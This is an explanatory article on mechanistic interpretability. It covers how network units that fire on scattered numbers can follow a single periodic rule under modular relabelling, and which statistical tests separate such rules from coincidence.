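# Periodic number features in neural networks and how to tell them from detectors of unrelated values

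## What does it mean for a unit in a network to fire on numbers far apart?

Neural networks that work with numbers often contain components that respond strongly to some numbers and hardly at all to others. These numbers can be far apart. One component might respond to 7, 17, 27 and 37. Another, in a network that does arithmetic modulo 113 (where counting returns to 0 after 112), might respond to 0, 13, 37, 50, 63, 76 and 100.

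The numbers 7, 17, 27 and 37 all end in 7 and are spaced ten apart. The seven values modulo 113 have no obvious pattern. They are unevenly spaced, include both odd and even numbers, and don't all end in the same digit. They may follow a rule that the usual numbering hides, or they may be unrelated. Telling these cases apart is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal values to work out how it produces its outputs.

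### Neurons, directions and thresholds

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The outputs of all the neurons in a layer are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron, and its response to an input is the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight falls on one axis. Here, "unit" means either a single neuron or a direction.

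Single units are not always worth examining. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points out that in a word embedding (the vector that represents a word or number at the network's input), nothing distinguishes the axes from other directions. One could transform the space and reverse the transformation in the next layer's weights, and the model would be identical. A function like the ReLU does distinguish the axes, because it acts on each one separately. The paper calls the axes of such a layer a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them.

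A unit's firing set is the set of numbers in some range for which its response exceeds a chosen threshold. The set depends heavily on that threshold. If a unit responds to the number n with cos(2π(n − 7)/10), its response is 1 at 7, 17 and 27, about 0.81 one step to either side, about 0.31 two steps away, and negative beyond that. A threshold of 0.9 gives the numbers that end in 7. A threshold of 0.5 gives those that end in 6, 7 or 8, and a threshold of zero, the natural one for a ReLU, gives half of all numbers.

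### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and repeats the example that helped popularize it, a neuron in a vision network that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Whether things appear unrelated depends on what the observer knows, so a unit that fires on 0, 13, 37 and 50 looks polysemantic to anyone who does not know a rule that connects those numbers.

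The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to put them in. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network keeps track of; Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions without firmly committing to any. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give about the smallest possible example. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), have to share one number, so the network stores the first minus the second. A positive value means that the first is present, and a negative value means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the difference is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear together on one input in ten thousand. Sharing therefore causes few errors when features are rare,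 but any unit that reads the shared number will respond to both features.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in a small network trained to represent five features of varying importance in only two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

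Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, because several other things also produce them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses. Shi and colleagues describe a network that has plenty of room for two features and stores them along two axes. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, although their directions are still at right angles. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that the random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron by chance, and that training can then strengthen the overlap, even with enough neurons for every feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list another proposal, that noise during training encourages a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Sometimes the features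 a neuron responds to are related. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) considers neurons that respond to both financial banks and river banks, where the overlap may come from the shared word rather than a lack of space.

Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. They also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found in 2021 that the inputs that most activate a randomly chosen direction show a coherent pattern about as often as those that most activate a real neuron, so judging units by eye may be unreliable.

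### Remainders, periods and phases

Unlike faces and cars, distant numbers can be related exactly by arithmetic. Dividing 17 by 5 leaves a remainder of 2, written 17 mod 5 = 2. All the numbers that leave the same remainder form a residue class, in this case 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, picture this as wrapping the numbers round a circle. If the numbers 0 to 5 are placed in order round a circle, the residue classes for division by 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and the members of each class are equally spaced.

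A repeating pattern has a period T, the distance after which it starts again. Its frequency f is the number of cycles it completes over the whole range, so f = N/T for a range of N numbers. Its phase is where in the cycle it peaks. If a unit fires on 7, 17, 27 and 37, its pattern has period 10 and phase 7. A period need not be a whole number. In arithmetic modulo 113, a wave with frequency 42 has a period of 113/42, or about 2.7, and its peaks mostly fall between whole numbers.

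### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency is present in a pattern. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for 0, 3, 6 and 9, and 0 for the other numbers from 0 to 11. To test frequency k, we draw an arrow of length 1 for each number n that the unit fires on, turn it through k × n/12 of a full circle, and add the arrows end to end. At frequency 1 the arrows are a quarter turn apart, so they cancel. At frequency 4 the arrow for 0 stays put and the arrows for 3, 6 and 9 make one, two and three full turns, so all four point the same way and their sum has length 4. The Fourier power is the square of that length, here 16. In general, if x(n) is the response to n and N is the number of inputs, the transform is F(k) = Σ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N) and the power is |F(k)|².

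Besides frequency 4, only frequencies 0 and 8 have any power. At frequency 0 the arrows don't turn, so the transform just adds up the responses, and analysts usually ignore the result. Frequency 8 is a mirror image of frequency 4, because waves with 4 and 8 cycles have the same heights at whole numbers. The responses therefore contain one cycle, with frequency 4 and period 12/4 = 3. Every frequency k has such a mirror image at N − k, which is why arithmetic modulo 113 has only 56 distinct nonzero frequencies.

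Another unit might fire on 0, 1, 4 and 6. That is also four of the twelve numbers, and the unit's total power, excluding frequency 0, is again 32. But that power is spread across the whole spectrum, with 4 at every even frequency and 2 at every odd one, so no cycle stands out.

It takes several frequencies to describe a pattern of sharp spikes, but only one to describe a smooth wave. A unit that responds with 1 to the numbers below 100 that end in 7, and with 0 to all others, has equal power at frequencies 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. All five peaks come from one rule about the last digit, so counting peaks doesn't reliably show how many rules are behind a unit's responses.

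### Modular addition and the number helix

Much of the evidence comes from small networks trained to add modulo a fixed number. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to take two numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. They found that the network places each number on circles, at five main frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The correct answer c is the one for which the waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),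 one for each frequency k, all peak together. Each neuron in this network responds to a pair, so to find the set of single numbers it fires on, one fixes b and varies a.

For language models, which learn numbers from ordinary text, the leading description is the generalized helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. They model the internal vector for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities, which are a itself plus cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The term in a gives a straight line, and each pair of cosine and sine terms gives a circle, except that for T = 2 the sine is zero at whole numbers and the cosine only distinguishes even from odd. Their interventions support this description for addition.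 In the terms of Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which describes similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B, the number 17 sits at 1 on the circle of 2, at 2 on the circle of 5 and at 7 on the circle of 10. It is unclear why models use the small circles when the circle of 100 already separates all the numbers. Goodfire guesses that large circles are imprecise. On the circle of 100, neighboring numbers such as 16 and 17 sit less than four degrees apart, and knowing which is odd and which is even helps to separate them.

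### Four explanations for a scattered firing set

When a unit fires on numbers far apart, the simplest explanation is that it follows one periodic rule. McCracken and colleagues build their theory on such neurons, whose input weights follow a cosine with one frequency and a phase for each input. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines a modular-addition network in which each of the 512 neurons settled on one frequency.

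A unit may also mix several periodic rules. For example, a unit that adds a wave of period 2 to a wave of period 5, both peaking at 0, and fires when the sum exceeds 1 will fire on 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16, 20 and so on. The gaps between these numbers are uneven even though both waves are regular. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) proves that training does not in general force a neuron onto a single frequency, and Kantamneni and Tegmark model individual neurons in GPT-J, one of their three language models, as sums over all four helix periods. A single rule can sometimes describe a mixture, however. Because 2 and 5 both divide 10, the unit above can also be described as firing on numbers that end in 0, 4 or 6.

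The unit may also be a composite detector, which fires on a union of cases that no single simple rule covers. Superposition or an accident of the starting weights could produce one. But it is easy to conclude too early that there is no rule. Earlier work on networks that multiply modulo a prime found power at all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent disorder came from using a transform suited to addition. With a transform suited to multiplication, the neurons group cleanly by frequency.

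The last explanation is that the periodic pattern is a by-product of learning which numbers are common, and the network never uses it to sort numbers by remainder. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a body of training text. The counts alone have Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people favour round numbers, so a network could pick up the pattern from them. This explanation can be true alongside either of the periodic ones, because a response can be perfectly regular and still play no part in the network's arithmetic.

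The choice matters because only a rule predicts how the unit will respond to numbers that nobody has tested. Suppose a researcher has tried a unit on the numbers up to 40 and found that it fires on 7, 17, 27 and 37. If it follows the last digit, it will also fire on 47 and 97. A failed prediction can be informative too, because it can show where a rule stops applying. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, so a rule that holds up to 97 may not extend to 107. We do not yet have a prediction to test for the unit in the modulo-113 network. Someone who had tried it only on the numbers up to 60 would have seen it fire on 0, 13, 37 and 50, with no apparent way to predict from those values that it also fires on 63, 76 and 100.

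## Why can one simple rule pick out values that look scattered?

The values 0, 13, 37, 50, 63, 76 and 100 lie close to the peaks of a single wave, cos(2π × 52a/113). Its frequency, 52, is one of the five main frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their network. The wave's period is 113/52, or about 2.17, and a unit that follows the wave responds most strongly where a peak lands almost exactly on a whole number. Six periods come to 13.04, seventeen to 36.94 and twenty-three to 49.98, so the unit responds strongly at 13, 37 and 50. With a threshold of 0.98, it fires on only those seven values.

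The values look scattered in the usual numerical order because adjacent numbers are almost half a cycle apart. For example, the unit's response is 1 at 0 and −0.97 at 1.

### Relabelling the values

Suppose a unit responds to an input a with cos(2πf(a − s)/p), where p is the modulus, f is the frequency and s is the value at which the response peaks. Adding p to f(a − s) turns the angle through a full circle, so the response depends only on the remainder of f(a − s) modulo p. Let m be this remainder, with remainders above p/2 counted as negative, so that 112 becomes −1 if p is 113. The response is then cos(2πm/p), which is highest at m = 0 and falls steadily on both sides. Whatever the threshold, the unit fires on the values for which m is close enough to 0.

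To see the pattern, we give each value a the new label f × a modulo p. The firing set becomes an unbroken run of labels. For f = 52 and s = 0, it looks like this:

| Value | 76 | 13 | 63 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Response | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.986 |

We can also generate the values from the labels. The value with label 1 is 50, because 52 × 50 = 2,600 = 23 × 113 + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113. This makes 50 the inverse of 52 modulo 113. Adding 50 to a value raises its label by one. Starting from 0, we get 50, 100 and then 150, which is 37 modulo 113. Repeatedly subtracting 50 from 0 gives 63, 13 and 76 modulo 113.

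Someone who had tried the unit only on the numbers up to 60 can now predict which larger numbers it will fire on. The four values that fired, 0, 13, 37 and 50, have the labels 0, −2, 3 and 1. A run from −2 to 3 must also include −1 and 2, so the unit should fire on 63 and 100. The label of 76 is −3, just outside that run, so the four values alone don't show whether the unit fires on it. The strength of the responses fits a wave that peaks at 0, which has the same height at 76 as at 37, so the unit should fire on 76 too.

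Changing the phase shifts the run of labels but leaves no gaps in it. If the same unit peaked at 7, it would fire on 7, 20, 44, 57, 70, 83 and 107, whose labels run from 22 to 28. Lowering the threshold makes the run longer. At a threshold of zero, the original unit fires on all 57 values with labels from −28 to 28. In numerical order, these begin 0, 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 20, which looks like a rule about even numbers with many exceptions.

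McCracken and colleagues call this relabelling "remapping" and call the inverse of f the step size. If f shares a factor with the modulus n, they divide both by their greatest common divisor before taking the inverse. Remapping turns every such wave into one of frequency 1, so neurons with different frequencies become comparable. They took one neuron from each of three kinds of network trained to add modulo 59, held the second input at 5 and plotted the response to the first. After remapping, each plot showed a single hump. (The formula they print for remapping multiplies in the wrong direction. Read literally, it would turn frequency 52 into frequency 8.)

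One of those networks came from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which had already compared the circles inside a network by the difference between adjacent numbers on each. The network contains neurons with frequency 15. The inverse of 15 modulo 59 is 4, and McCracken and colleagues point out that a frequency-15 neuron that fires strongly at a also fires strongly at a + 4 and a − 4.

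### Approximate cosets

The same pattern is tidier for some moduli. With frequency 11 and modulus 66, the period is exactly 6. All eleven multiples of 6 produce a response of 1, numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6 produce 0.5, and the rest produce negative responses. The unit has the same response to every member of a residue class, which group theory calls a coset.

With frequency 11 and modulus 67, the period is about 6.09, so the multiples of 6 drift away from the peaks. The response falls from 1 at 0 to 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.59 at 60. The step size is 61, which equals −6 modulo 67, so the strongest responses are at 0, at 6, 12 and 18 on one side, and at 61, 55 and 49 on the other. A threshold of 0.9 picks out nine values, only five of which are multiples of 6, whereas with modulus 66 it would pick out a complete residue class modulo 6.

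McCracken and colleagues found that networks often learned one frequency that gave exact residue classes alongside others that didn't, and that both kinds of neuron behaved in much the same way. They had expected networks to rely on exact classes wherever the modulus allowed it. A preference for exact classes appeared in every architecture they trained modulo 66, but across 100,000 networks trained modulo 91 (7 × 13), all frequencies turned up about equally often.

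An approximate coset, a looser version of a coset, is a set of the form {c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}, where d is the step size. The seven values 0, 13, 37, 50, 63, 76 and 100 modulo 113 are the approximate coset with c = 0, d = 50 and three steps in each direction.

McCracken and colleagues then prove that ReLU neurons in a network's first layer fire only on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers fire on linear combinations of these cosets. The proof assumes that each first-layer neuron is already sinusoidal, meaning that its input weights have a single frequency and its output weights follow a cosine of the same frequency that peaks at the sum of the two input phases. Given this assumption, the result follows almost immediately from the relabelling argument. They acknowledge this, and it is why they spend most of the paper testing the assumption.

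A composite detector isn't sinusoidal, so the theorem can't rule one out, and only measurements of trained neurons can. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) treats the sinusoidal form as an empirical fact about first layers. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise reports that each neuron in a trained two-layer network ends up with a single frequency.

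The theorem also puts no useful limit on how long the run can be. Suppose we fix b and vary a in the modulo-113 network. The neuron adds two cosines and fires when the total is positive. If b is at its peak, the second cosine equals 1, so the neuron fires at least weakly on all 113 values of a. If b is a quarter of a cycle from its peak, the neuron fires on about half of them, and if b is close to a trough, it fires only on a few values around the first cosine's peak. All of these sets count as approximate cosets. A neuron that fires on an approximate coset can therefore be very selective or hardly selective at all, although the theorem guarantees that its firing set has no holes after relabelling.

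### Combining several runs

Because a neuron responds almost equally to neighbouring labels, one frequency can't reliably identify an answer, so several have to be combined. The exact version of this idea is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits arithmetic with a composite modulus into smaller problems. To add 19 and 27 modulo 35, we can work modulo 5 and modulo 7 separately. Modulo 5, the remainders are 4 and 2, which add up to 1. Modulo 7, they are 5 and 6, which add up to 4. The numbers below 35 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 are 1, 6, 11, 16, 21, 26 and 31, and those that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7 are 4, 11, 18, 25 and 32. Only 11 is in both lists, and 19 + 27 = 46, which is 11 modulo 35.

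A prime such as 113 can't be split like this. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, and call the method the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Together, the neurons with frequency f give each candidate answer a score of about cos(2πfe/113), where e is the candidate's error. At frequency 52, a candidate that is wrong by 50 scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.997, because 35 × 50 is 55 modulo 113, which is nearly half a circle. If we add up the scores at all five of Nanda and colleagues' frequencies with equal weights, the correct answer gets 5 and the candidate gets about 0.11.

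Whether two numbers are close depends on the frequency, and one network can use several frequencies at once. Zhong and colleagues found a network whose main circles had companion circles with half the step size, and therefore twice the frequency. Numbers on nearly opposite sides of a main circle sit close together on its companion. Modulo 113, for example, 88 is as far from 0 as a number can be at frequency 52, but right next to 0 at frequency 104.

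### Ordinary whole numbers

The same idea applies to numbers that don't wrap round. 7 and 17 are ten apart on a line but in the same place on the circle of 10. The formula needs no modulus here. The research notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* explain that the division by 113 comes from working with a bounded set of numbers, and that for an unbounded range one can just state the period.

Wrapping the number line round a circle loses information. On a circle of 10, for example, 7 and 17 land on the same point. The unit with modulus 66 loses information in the same way, but relabelling modulo 113 can always be undone because it gives every value its own label.

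The last digits may also look scattered, but relabelling them can help. A unit with period 3⅓ that peaks at 0 and has a threshold of 0.8 fires on the numbers that end in 0, 3 or 7. If we multiply those digits by 3 and keep the last digit of each result, we get 0, 9 and 1, which are neighbours on the circle of 10.

### What counts as unrelated

One might object that any set of values becomes a run if we can renumber the values however we like. The numbers 0 and 50 are neighbours only if we measure distance after multiplying by 52. We could equally take any seven values, label them −3 to 3 and assign the remaining labels at random. Every unit would then follow one simple rule, and there would be no composite detectors.

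Counting shared properties doesn't show which numbers are more alike, because every pair shares equally many if any set of numbers counts as a property. For example, a quarter of all possible sets contain both 0 and 1, and a quarter contain both 0 and 50.

Newman (1928) raised the objection in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replying to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can know the structure of the external world but nothing else about it. Newman pointed out that we can organise any collection of things into any structure, provided that the collection has the right number of members. So if we know only that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things there are. Newman argued that a structure is informative only when it comes from "a given, definite, relation".

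*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises much the same problem for interpretability. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers can fit a map between the network's internal values and the algorithm's variables, then swap internal values between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also achieved a perfect match with randomly weighted language models on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly. They conclude that the method is uninformative unless researchers limit the maps in advance.

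For modular addition, the task provides such a limit. It makes sense to allow only relabellings that preserve sums, so that the label of a + b is the label of a plus the label of b. The only relabellings that do this multiply every number by a constant, because any number a is 1 added to itself a times, so its label must be a times the label of 1. Once we give 1 the label 52, every other label is fixed. For example, 13 and 37 get the labels −2 and 3, and their sum, 50, gets the label 1.

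Many sets cannot be turned into a run of neighbours by multiplying every value by the same number modulo 113. Any two values can be made neighbours this way, so the test is uninformative for a unit that fires on only two values. For three values, twice the middle value must equal the sum of the other two modulo 113, because the middle value of a run is halfway between the others. The set {0, 13, 100} passes with 0 in the middle, because 13 + 100 is 0 modulo 113. A unit that fires on 0, 1 and 3 but not on 2 fails whichever value we put in the middle, even though its values are closer together on the number line.

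Whether a unit counts as "composite" depends on which relabellings we allow. A network that multiplies needs different relabellings from one that adds, which is why *The Discrete-Log Clock* found order where earlier work had seen disorder. A unit that fires on 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 would fail the multiplication test even though its rule, perfect squares, is simple. The choice of relabellings is harder to justify for language models, because no single task determines which ones make sense. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 are natural candidates for numbers written in decimal, but a model need not use them.

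Even after fixing the family of rules in advance, the researcher still has some freedom, because they normally choose the multiplier after seeing the unit's responses. With 56 frequencies to try, some sets of unrelated values will form a run by chance, so a run is good evidence of a rule only if this rarely happens.

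## How much regularity rules out coincidence?

For modulus 113, we can count exactly how often unrelated values form a run. A starting value and a step size determine a run of a given size. There are 113 starting values but only 56 distinct step sizes, because stepping by d from one end gives the same values as stepping by −d from the other. That makes 113 × 56 = 6,328 runs of seven values, and the same number of runs of two, three, four or five. The number of possible sets, however, grows rapidly with size.

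| Values in the set | Possible sets | Share that are runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6,328 | all |
| 3 | 234,136 | 1 in 37 (2.7%) |
| 4 | 6,438,740 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 140,364,532 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 7 | about 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | about 1 in 6.1 million |

A run of three is weak evidence, especially if the researcher has looked at many units. In a layer of 512 neurons that each fire on three random values, about 14 will fire on a run. If each fires on seven instead, the chance that any of them fires on a run is about 1 in 12,000. The researcher should also choose a threshold beforehand, because every extra threshold gives each unit another chance to produce a run.

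These odds rule out coincidence, but not other causes of a regular pattern. For example, a unit might fire on 1 to 7 because small numbers are common in its training data, and those values form a run with a step size of 1.

### Description length

The count does not capture the partial regularity of a unit that fires on six values from a run and one value outside it. A more flexible measure is the length of the shortest description of the firing set. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald starts from the observation that any regularity in data lets us describe the data more briefly. A short program can print 2,500 repetitions of 0001, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole list.

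We measure the length of a description in bits. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of the 3.9 × 10¹⁰ seven-value sets takes about 35.2. If the set is a run, we can instead give its frequency (one of 56, or 5.8 bits) and its position (one of 113, or 6.8 bits), which takes 12.6 in total. Both figures assume that we already know the set has seven values, and both need one more bit to state which kind of description follows. Describing the set as a run therefore saves about 22.5 bits. Each bit saved halves the odds of a coincidence, which gives the 1 in 6.1 million in the table. Describing a pair of values as a run saves nothing, because either description takes 12.6 bits.

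Grünwald calls this a two-part code. The first part describes a rule and the second describes whatever the rule leaves open, and the best rule is the one with the smallest total. A perfect run leaves nothing open. If one of its seven values has been swapped for another, we need 2.8 bits to identify the missing value and 6.7 to identify its replacement, which brings the total to 22.2. With two swaps the total is 29.5 bits. With three it is 35.3, so the rule no longer saves anything over a plain list. (These totals leave out the bit or two needed to state the number of swaps.)

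The same calculation works for a unit that follows more than one rule. Describing the seven values as a run of four and a run of three at another frequency takes 25.3 bits, plus a little to state the sizes of the runs. That is still well below the 35.2 bits needed to list the values individually. If we have to split them into two pairs and a triple, the description takes 37.9 bits, which is longer than the list.

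The result depends on the code. Grünwald warns that a rule can be very long under one code and short under another, so the procedure "is in danger of becoming arbitrary". As with relabelling, we have to choose the code before looking at the unit, because otherwise we could choose one that gives any set we like a one-bit name.

Graded responses add a difficulty, because a description of a wave has to round its height and phase to some precision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the choice of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code. A prequential code avoids this problem by predicting each response from the earlier ones and encoding only what the predictions miss.

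### Correcting for the search over frequencies

The discrete Fourier transform can also measure how close an imperfect run is to a regular one. For the set 0, 13, 37, 50, 63, 76 and 100, the seven arrows at frequency 52 add up to a length of 6.96, out of a possible 7. For seven values chosen at random, the typical length at any one frequency is only about 2.6. But a researcher who doesn't know the frequency will try all 56 and report the largest length. For random values that is usually around 5, so a largest length of 5 isn't strong evidence of a cycle.

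VanderPlas (2017), in *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram*, a guide to finding periodic signals in astronomical data, uses dice to explain the problem. One die has a 1 in 3 chance of showing more than 4, but the chance that at least one of ten dice does is 98%. If noise has a chance q of producing a large enough peak at one frequency, its chance of doing so at one or more of M independent frequencies is 1 − (1 − q)^M, which VanderPlas calls the false alarm probability. For seven random values modulo 113, the chance of reaching a length of 5 is a little under 2% at one frequency and about 60% for at least one of 56 frequencies.

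*Detectability of Extrasolar Planets in Radial Velocity Surveys* says that N evenly spaced measurements have N/2 independent frequencies, which fits the 56 frequencies for modulus 113. Trying the periods in between adds tests, but neighbouring tests give similar results. Particle physicists have the same problem when they look for a new particle at many possible masses. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) finds that the correction for multiple tests is close to the number of points searched when they are far apart, and levels off well below that number when they are close together.

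For perfect runs, the correction is a factor of exactly 56. Seven random values have about a 1 in 342 million chance of forming a run at a frequency chosen in advance, and a 1 in 6.1 million chance of forming one at any frequency. Even after this correction, a length of 6.96 is overwhelming evidence against chance. Description length includes the same correction by counting the 5.8 bits needed to specify the frequency.

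### Fourier concentration and IPR

Another approach is to ask how much of a unit's Fourier power sits in a few frequencies. Let P(k) be the power at frequency k plus the power at its mirror image, for k from 1 to 56. The simplest measure is Fourier concentration, the share of the total at the strongest frequency:

C = max P(k) / Σ P(k)

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) takes every frequency into account:

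IPR = Σ P(k)² / (Σ P(k))²

Both equal 1 when all the power is at one frequency, and 1/56 (about 0.018) when all 56 frequencies have equal power. If n frequencies share the power equally, the IPR is 1/n.

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) applied the IPR, a measure of localization from physics, to the weights of networks trained on modular arithmetic. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) averaged it over each neuron's three sets of weights, two for the inputs and one for the output, and used the average to sort neurons.

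Published scores are hard to compare because the conventions differ. The formula above counts each frequency together with its mirror image, so a single wave scores 1. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) likewise gives a score of 1 for the exact periodic solution. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, count the two separately, which halves every score. On their scale, a single wave scores 1/2 and unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. A score of 0.5 therefore means a single frequency on their scale but an equal mixture of two under the formula above, so we can't tell these cases apart without knowing which convention was used.

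Sometimes the convention is unclear even within a paper. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) report mean scores of 0.43 for networks that grokked and 0.53 for networks that learned steadily. They interpret an average of about 1/2 as a sign that each neuron handles the sine and cosine of a single frequency. But no unit can score above 0.5 if mirror images count separately and frequency 0 is left out, so they must have counted differently to get a mean of 0.53.

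A high or rising score also needs a baseline. Mehendale and Chopra tested whether a rise in IPR could predict that a network was about to generalize. IPR rose beforehand in nearly every transformer that later generalized, but it also rose in all seven that never did. In another architecture, it rose in all five networks they trained on random answers.

### Why a periodic unit can score badly

The same unit can get very different scores depending on what we measure. The table uses the unit that responds with cos(2π × 52a/113).

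| What we measure | Concentration | IPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The response itself | 100% | 1 |
| The response after a ReLU | 84% | 0.73 |
| Firing set at threshold 0 (57 values) | 81% | 0.67 |
| Firing set at threshold 0.98 (7 values) | 13% | 0.086 |
| Seven random values, on average | about 7% | about 0.033 |

Thresholding gives the wave sharp edges, which add frequencies that are multiples of the original, and a narrower firing set needs more of them. A researcher who set a cutoff of 0.5 for periodic units would therefore reject the seven-value firing set, even though it comes from a perfect wave. It makes more sense to score the responses before thresholding, and to compare a firing set only with others of the same size.

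In modular arithmetic, the multiples of a frequency are hard to recognize. Twice 52 is 104, whose mirror image modulo 113 is 9. Three times 52 is 156, which reduces to 43. Four times 52 is 208, which reduces to 95, whose mirror image is 18. The spectrum of the seven-value set therefore has peaks at 52, 9, 43 and 18, with arrow lengths of 6.96, 6.83, 6.62 and 6.33, and could easily be mistaken for a mixture of four unrelated rules.

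VanderPlas recommends checking for peaks at a half and a third of the strongest frequency, in case the strongest frequency is a multiple of one of these. We can do the same modulo 113, but every frequency is some multiple of 52 modulo 113, so only a series of small multiples with steadily shrinking peaks is good evidence of a single rule.

A neuron can also respond at a single frequency that differs from the frequency of its weights. One of Mehendale and Chopra's networks squares the input to each neuron instead of applying a ReLU, and the square of a cosine is a constant plus a cosine of twice the frequency. When one input varies and the other contributes nothing, a neuron with weights at frequency 52 can therefore respond at frequency 104.

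On ordinary whole numbers, the choice of range causes further errors. The numbers from 0 to 99 contain 14.3 cycles of a wave with period 7, but the discrete Fourier transform only tests whole numbers of cycles. About three quarters of the wave's power falls at frequency 14, about an eighth at 15 and most of the rest nearby, which lowers the IPR to about 0.6. VanderPlas points out that the width of a peak depends on the length of the range, and that neither more measurements nor cleaner ones will make it narrower. Testing the numbers from 0 to 97 would fix the problem for this wave, because that range contains 98 numbers, a multiple of 7. A researcher who doesn't know the period can fit waves of any period directly, but this requires a larger search.

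A period of 100 is harder to establish because a wave with that period completes only one cycle over the numbers from 0 to 99. We can't tell it from a single hump that never repeats. Even a unit whose response grows with the number has 61% of its power at frequency 1, so its highest peak would be at a period of 100.

### Shuffling the numbers

The scores are more useful when we compare them with those the same responses produce in random order. We shuffle the unit's responses among the numbers, search all the frequencies again and record the best score. We repeat this many times and count how often a shuffled version scores at least as high as the original. Because we run the same search on every shuffled version, the comparison already corrects for trying many frequencies. Shuffling also preserves the distribution of responses, so we compare a sharply tuned unit only with equally sharp ones.

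VanderPlas describes a closely related test that draws new responses at random from the observed ones, with repeats allowed. As a rule of thumb, estimating a false alarm probability of r takes about 10/r repetitions. If we test 512 units and want at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the false alarm probability for each unit can be at most about 1 in 10,000, which takes about 100,000 shuffles per unit to estimate. For the seven-value run, we can get the odds by counting, while confirming them by shuffling would take about 61 million shuffles.

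The test's false alarm probability is the chance that a unit that isn't periodic will pass by luck. VanderPlas says people commonly confuse this with the chance that a unit that passes isn't periodic. Suppose that 10 units out of 1,000 are periodic and the false alarm probability is 1%. About 10 of the other 990 will pass by luck, so even if all 10 periodic units pass, only about half of the units that pass will be periodic.

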